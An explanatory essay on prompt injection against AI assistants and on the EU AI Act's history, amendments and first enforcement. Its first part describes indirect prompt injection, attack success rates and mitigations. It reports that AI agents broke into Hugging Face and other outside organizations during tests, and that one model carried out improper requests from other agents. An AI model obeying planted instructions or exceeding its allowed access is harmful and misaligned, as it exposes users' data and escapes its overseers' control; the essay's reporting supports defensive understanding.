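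The mass scams do not seem to have arrived. Most of the well-documented cases are demonstrations by researchers who told the company first or published a warning, though CX Today mentions several in which attackers extracted customer data. In December 2025 David C still described a wave of breaches as something that "may follow", and compared the situation to the years before SQL injection attacks peaked in about 2010. Heikkilä was right that the products exposed people to these attacks, but criminals have exploited them less than the word "disaster" suggested, perhaps because ordinary phishing is cheap and still works.

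Her claim that there was no complete fix has held up well. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web. Guinness reports in *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack* that the NCSC had earlier advised developers to treat language models like beta software. Users can expect the makers of beta software to repair it, but David C later took a gloomier view. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever deal with prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers dealt with SQL injection.

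### How often injections succeed

But attacks fail much more often than they used to. Most of the figures come from system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. VentureBeat summarized Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Test of indirect injection | Success rate |
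|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser attacks, safeguards off | 31.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser attacks, safeguards on | 0.5% per attempt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Outside test, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Outside test, at least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |

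The companies use different tests, so the table cannot show whose model is safer. As TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out, the percentages are not the odds of a real breach either. An attacker also needs the victim's assistant to have access to something valuable. But planted text takes little effort to send. If a million assistants read a malicious email and 0.21% of them acted on it, there would be 2,100 victims.

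Progress has also been uneven. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that persistent attackers got past Claude Opus 4.6's defenses more than half the time in one setting. Researchers cited in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticized Anthropic for only quietly mentioning that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections. Later, in September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside test.

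OpenAI has begun testing how agents respond to instructions from other agents, a newer danger. The test draws on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In the test, an agent with a browsing task finds a message board full of improper requests, such as requests for private information. GPT-5.6 Sol carried them out in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, though OpenAI had designed the test to provoke this behavior.

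Tramèr, who had predicted the disaster in 2023, told MIT Technology Review in July 2026 that leading models were "much harder to prompt-inject now", but that this might not be enough for highly sensitive uses. His caution seems right. In October 2026, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that several leading models still treated planted text as the user's own request, though the tests favoured the attacker.

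### Limiting what an assistant can do

Since some injections will succeed, David C advises developers to limit the damage with ordinary software that a prompt cannot override. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Anna's assistant could still summarize the stranger's newsletter, but it could not search her mailbox or send anything while doing so. The summary would still include the pancakes, but the assistant would not leak her private information.

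Meta published a similar principle, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025, which Willison (2025) discussed on his blog. Under this rule, an agent may read untrusted text, have access to private data, or change things and communicate with the outside world, but it should not do all three without a person's supervision. For some jobs, a developer can avoid using a general language model. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) suggests that a narrow model that reads license plates might work better for a traffic camera.

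These limits are more dependable than training, but they remove some of the usefulness the companies are selling. An assistant that answers strangers' emails by checking its owner's private calendar needs all three of the abilities in Meta's rule. Asking the owner to approve each reply makes the assistant safer but less useful, and approval works only if the owner can recognize a bad reply. Willison thought it was unfair of Anthropic to tell Cowork's users, many of whom are not programmers, to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

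## The EU AI Act, from leaked draft to adopted law

The EU AI Act is binding, unlike advice such as Meta's rule. Heikkilä was reporting on the Act before the European Commission published a first version. On 14 April 2021, while still at Politico, she described a leaked draft in *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence* (2021). The Commission wanted to ban some uses of AI and keep other systems off the European market unless they met its standards. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their turnover.

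In March 2024 Heikkilä told readers of The Algorithm that she had been the first reporter to get an early draft of the AI Act. Coverage from the time fits this. TechSpot's *EU planning to ban AI used in mass surveillance*, for example, cited Politico as its source for the 81-page document.

The Commission published its official proposal on 21 April, a week after the leak. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted the same day, in *Draft EU Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Proposes Fines of up to 6%*, that the maximum fine had risen to €30 million or 6% of turnover, whichever was higher. Another law firm, Akin Gump, explains in *How the EU artificial intelligence draft regulation could affect your business* that 6% applied to certain breaches and the leaked figure, 4% or €20 million, to others. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine rose from €400 million to €600 million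 in a week, and the adopted law raised it to €700 million.

More importantly, the leaked draft would have prohibited the indiscriminate surveillance of everyone, while the proposal contained a narrower ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes. The proposal kept the ban on social scoring, in which a government rates people by their behavior and treats them worse for a low score. It also kept the leaked draft's exclusion of military AI, which Science Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don't comply* (2021) had reported.

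### How the Act sorts AI by risk

The Act regulates most AI according to its use, and it prohibits a few uses. For example, nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping people's photos from the web, as the American company Clearview AI did.

A high-risk system is legal, but its developer has to meet certain requirements. The European Commission gives the example of software that assesses whether somebody can get a certain job. The developer of such software has to look for and reduce risks such as discrimination, use suitable training data, document how the software works and design it so that a person can overrule it. For most uses on the Act's list of high-risk uses, developers check their own compliance. A developer can also conclude that a product with a listed use poses no significant risk, but has to write down its reasons and register the product.

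Other rules concern transparency. A bank with a customer-service chatbot must tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Companies must label deepfakes, and developers of image generators must mark the generated pictures in a way that software can detect. The Act adds no new duties for most other uses, such as spam filters.

This scheme works well for a product with a definite purpose, but a large language model doesn't have one. The same model can write a birthday poem, which the Act hardly regulates, or rank job applicants, which is high-risk. The 2021 proposal had no rules for such models, so lawmakers later added duties for anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model. OpenAI, for instance, has to document the models behind ChatGPT, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The summary may help artists who object to scraping,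 but it doesn't let them veto the use of their work.

The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this category. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The threshold is useful because developers can calculate before training starts whether a model will exceed it. But the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount.

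### From ChatGPT to the December deal

The European Parliament and the member states' governments both had to agree to the law. The governments adopted their position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. They wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but left the Commission to work out how later.

Six months later, few people in Brussels thought that was enough. Police Professional's *EU's landmark regulation of AI risks compromising public safety* summarizes Parliament's position of June 2023. Developers would have to assess and reduce the risks of their models and register them before release. Companies offering chatbots like ChatGPT would also need safeguards against illegal content. Parliament exempted research and some open-source components. It also wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public, which most governments opposed.

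The negotiations then stalled over general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for them and proposed codes of conduct instead. The Technically Optimistic newsletter *The First Act* attributed the impasse to worries about European companies such as the French start-up Mistral, and remarked that countries without such a company can more easily support strict rules.

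Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December. In *Five things you need to know about the EU's new AI Act*, the 11 December issue, Heikkilä (2023) wrote that the final talks lasted nearly 40 hours, consistent with the 38 hours given in Stephenson Harwood's *The EU AI Act*. She explained the high-risk requirements correctly and told readers that the "vast majority" of AI uses would get a free pass.

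Heikkilä gave the details in a longer article, which AIPressRoom reposted. Her first takeaway was that the rules were binding. Technology companies like to talk about ethics, she wrote, but they can change their ethics policies whenever they want, and their responsible-AI teams are often among the first laid off. Her second takeaway was that AI companies still had "a lot of wiggle room".

The article overstates one duty when it says that all organizations offering essential services, such as banks and insurers, would have to assess how their AI affects people's rights. Under the adopted law, private banks have to do so only for AI that judges customers' creditworthiness, and insurers only for AI that prices life or health insurance. Heikkilä had no final text to check. *What's not in the EU AI Act deal*, by the digital rights group Access Now, warned at the time that the deal did not include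 one and that officials could still get definitions and exceptions wrong in upcoming technical meetings.

Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Silicon Republic.

### Objections from rights groups and industry

Access Now called the result a failure for human rights. Its policy analyst Caterina Rodelli told Computer Weekly that the Act did not meaningfully ban police and migration authorities from using the most dangerous systems. Other campaigners objected to the national security exemption, which a government could use to introduce mass biometric surveillance that the Act otherwise prohibits.

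Rights groups also thought the high-risk rules were weak. In a joint statement that AlgorithmWatch (2024) published, they pointed out that organizations using high-risk systems must list the risks to people but have no explicit duty to decide whether those risks are acceptable or to prevent them. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers had also removed a requirement to consult the people affected.

Governments replied that bans were too blunt and that safeguards would prevent abuse. An opinion piece in Euronews (2023) countered that the same governments were asking to exempt their police and migration authorities from those safeguards. This was a good answer, because a government cannot consistently argue that safeguards make a ban unnecessary while asking to be exempt from them.

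Later events gave the critics some support. Tech Policy Press' *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality* reports that Austria used facial recognition to track climate activists and that Hungary legalized its use at Pride marches. The Act bans only live identification. Hungarian police who identified marchers on the spot would probably be breaking the ban, because attending a forbidden march is not one of the serious crimes the Act exempts. Police can legally film the crowd and search for the faces afterwards, which the Act classifies as high-risk.

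Industry complained about the cost. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, predicted that Europeans would pay for lawyers while their competitors elsewhere paid for programmers, according to The Week's *The EU's landmark AI Act 'rushed' out as countdown begins on compliance*. Andreas Cleve, chief executive of a Danish healthcare start-up, feared that the expense would make it very hard for small technology companies to succeed in Europe. France still had reservations after the deal and said it would keep pressing for a final text that preserved "the capacity for innovation", Access Now noted.

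Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators, said the deal had been worth the long effort, Fortune (2023) reported. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's technology chief, had made a more substantial argument for the law in 2021. She called trust in AI "a must, not a nice to have", Gadgets 360 reported, and the Commission expected people and businesses to adopt AI more readily if they trusted it. The Commission may be right, but nobody can test this yet for the high-risk rules, which are the expensive part of the law and still do not apply.

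### The March 2024 issue against the law

The week after Parliament's vote, Heikkilä told readers of The Algorithm what would and would not change. She listed the bans and added "some pretty huge caveats", a phrase that Biometric Update's *Rights groups criticize EU AI Act for inadequate protections against potential abuse* repeated. The main caveat was that police could still use facial recognition in public to fight serious crime. This was accurate, although police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

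Heikkilä welcomed the duty to mark AI-generated content but warned that watermarks were experimental and easy to tamper with. Lawmakers had seen the same problem, and the Act requires marks to be reliable only as far as is technically feasible. A developer can therefore comply with the Act even if a determined forger can remove its mark.

Heikkilä also wrote that free open-source models would be exempt from many of the obligations if their developers published the models' details, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The exemption is fairly narrow. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and they lose the exemption if the model poses a systemic risk.

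The dates in the issue were too early. Heikkilä expected the law to enter into force in May and the first bans to follow by the end of the year. Governments gave their final approval in May, but the law entered into force on 1 August 2024 and the bans applied from 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The errors made little difference to readers, and the second followed from the first, because the bans were to apply six months after entry into force.

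Another passage could have misled readers more. It named healthcare, education and policing as areas where AI poses a high risk, then implied that the Act would ban these uses by the end of the year. Read literally, this meant that hospitals would have to stop using software that helps doctors diagnose patients. The Act lets hospitals keep this software if the developer meets the requirements. Heikkilä had explained this in December, so the passage looks like a writing slip. The terms are easy to confuse. Her 2021 story had applied "high-risk" to the uses that the Commission wanted to ban, but in the adopted law the term covers only systems that companies may sell.

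### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. These are the dates that now apply:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
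| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks from generators already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
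| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The official reason for the delay, given in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is that the technical standards for compliance and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were not ready on time. Parliament had backed a delay in March by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Industry had a fair complaint, since it is hard for companies to prepare for compliance checks before the standards are written.

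But the sixteen-month delay lets more products escape the rules, some of them for years. A company that puts a hiring program on the market before December 2027 can generally keep selling it afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The delay also postpones the limits on searching for faces in recorded video. These limits are the Act's main safeguard against a method that its ban does not cover, and police do not have to follow them for now.

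The omnibus made the law stricter on AI-generated sexual images, the subject of Heikkilä's Lensa story. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. Lawmakers responded by banning AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

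The ban covers apps built for "nudification". It also covers other systems if they can foreseeably and repeatably produce such images and the developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. That describes Lensa fairly well, because the app repeatedly generated undressed images of women who had not asked for them, apparently with an available safety filter turned off. But the ban excludes cartoonish pictures, so it probably would not have covered the avatars that made Heikkilä look like an anime character.

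National authorities have to enforce this ban in most cases. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns about Belgium, Austria and Croatia, which still lacked a proper framework for enforcement.

### The first enforcement

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself. Since August it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

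The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Until then, Mätzler had found the office very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

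The first hard case concerns AI agents that broke into other organizations' computers during tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) adds in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Commission's questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

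Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and it is hard to count an escape from a laboratory as one. The lawyers' argument is strongest for models that nobody outside the company can use yet. If this argument succeeds, the AI Office will have the least authority over a new model in the months before release, when its developer is also least sure what it can do.
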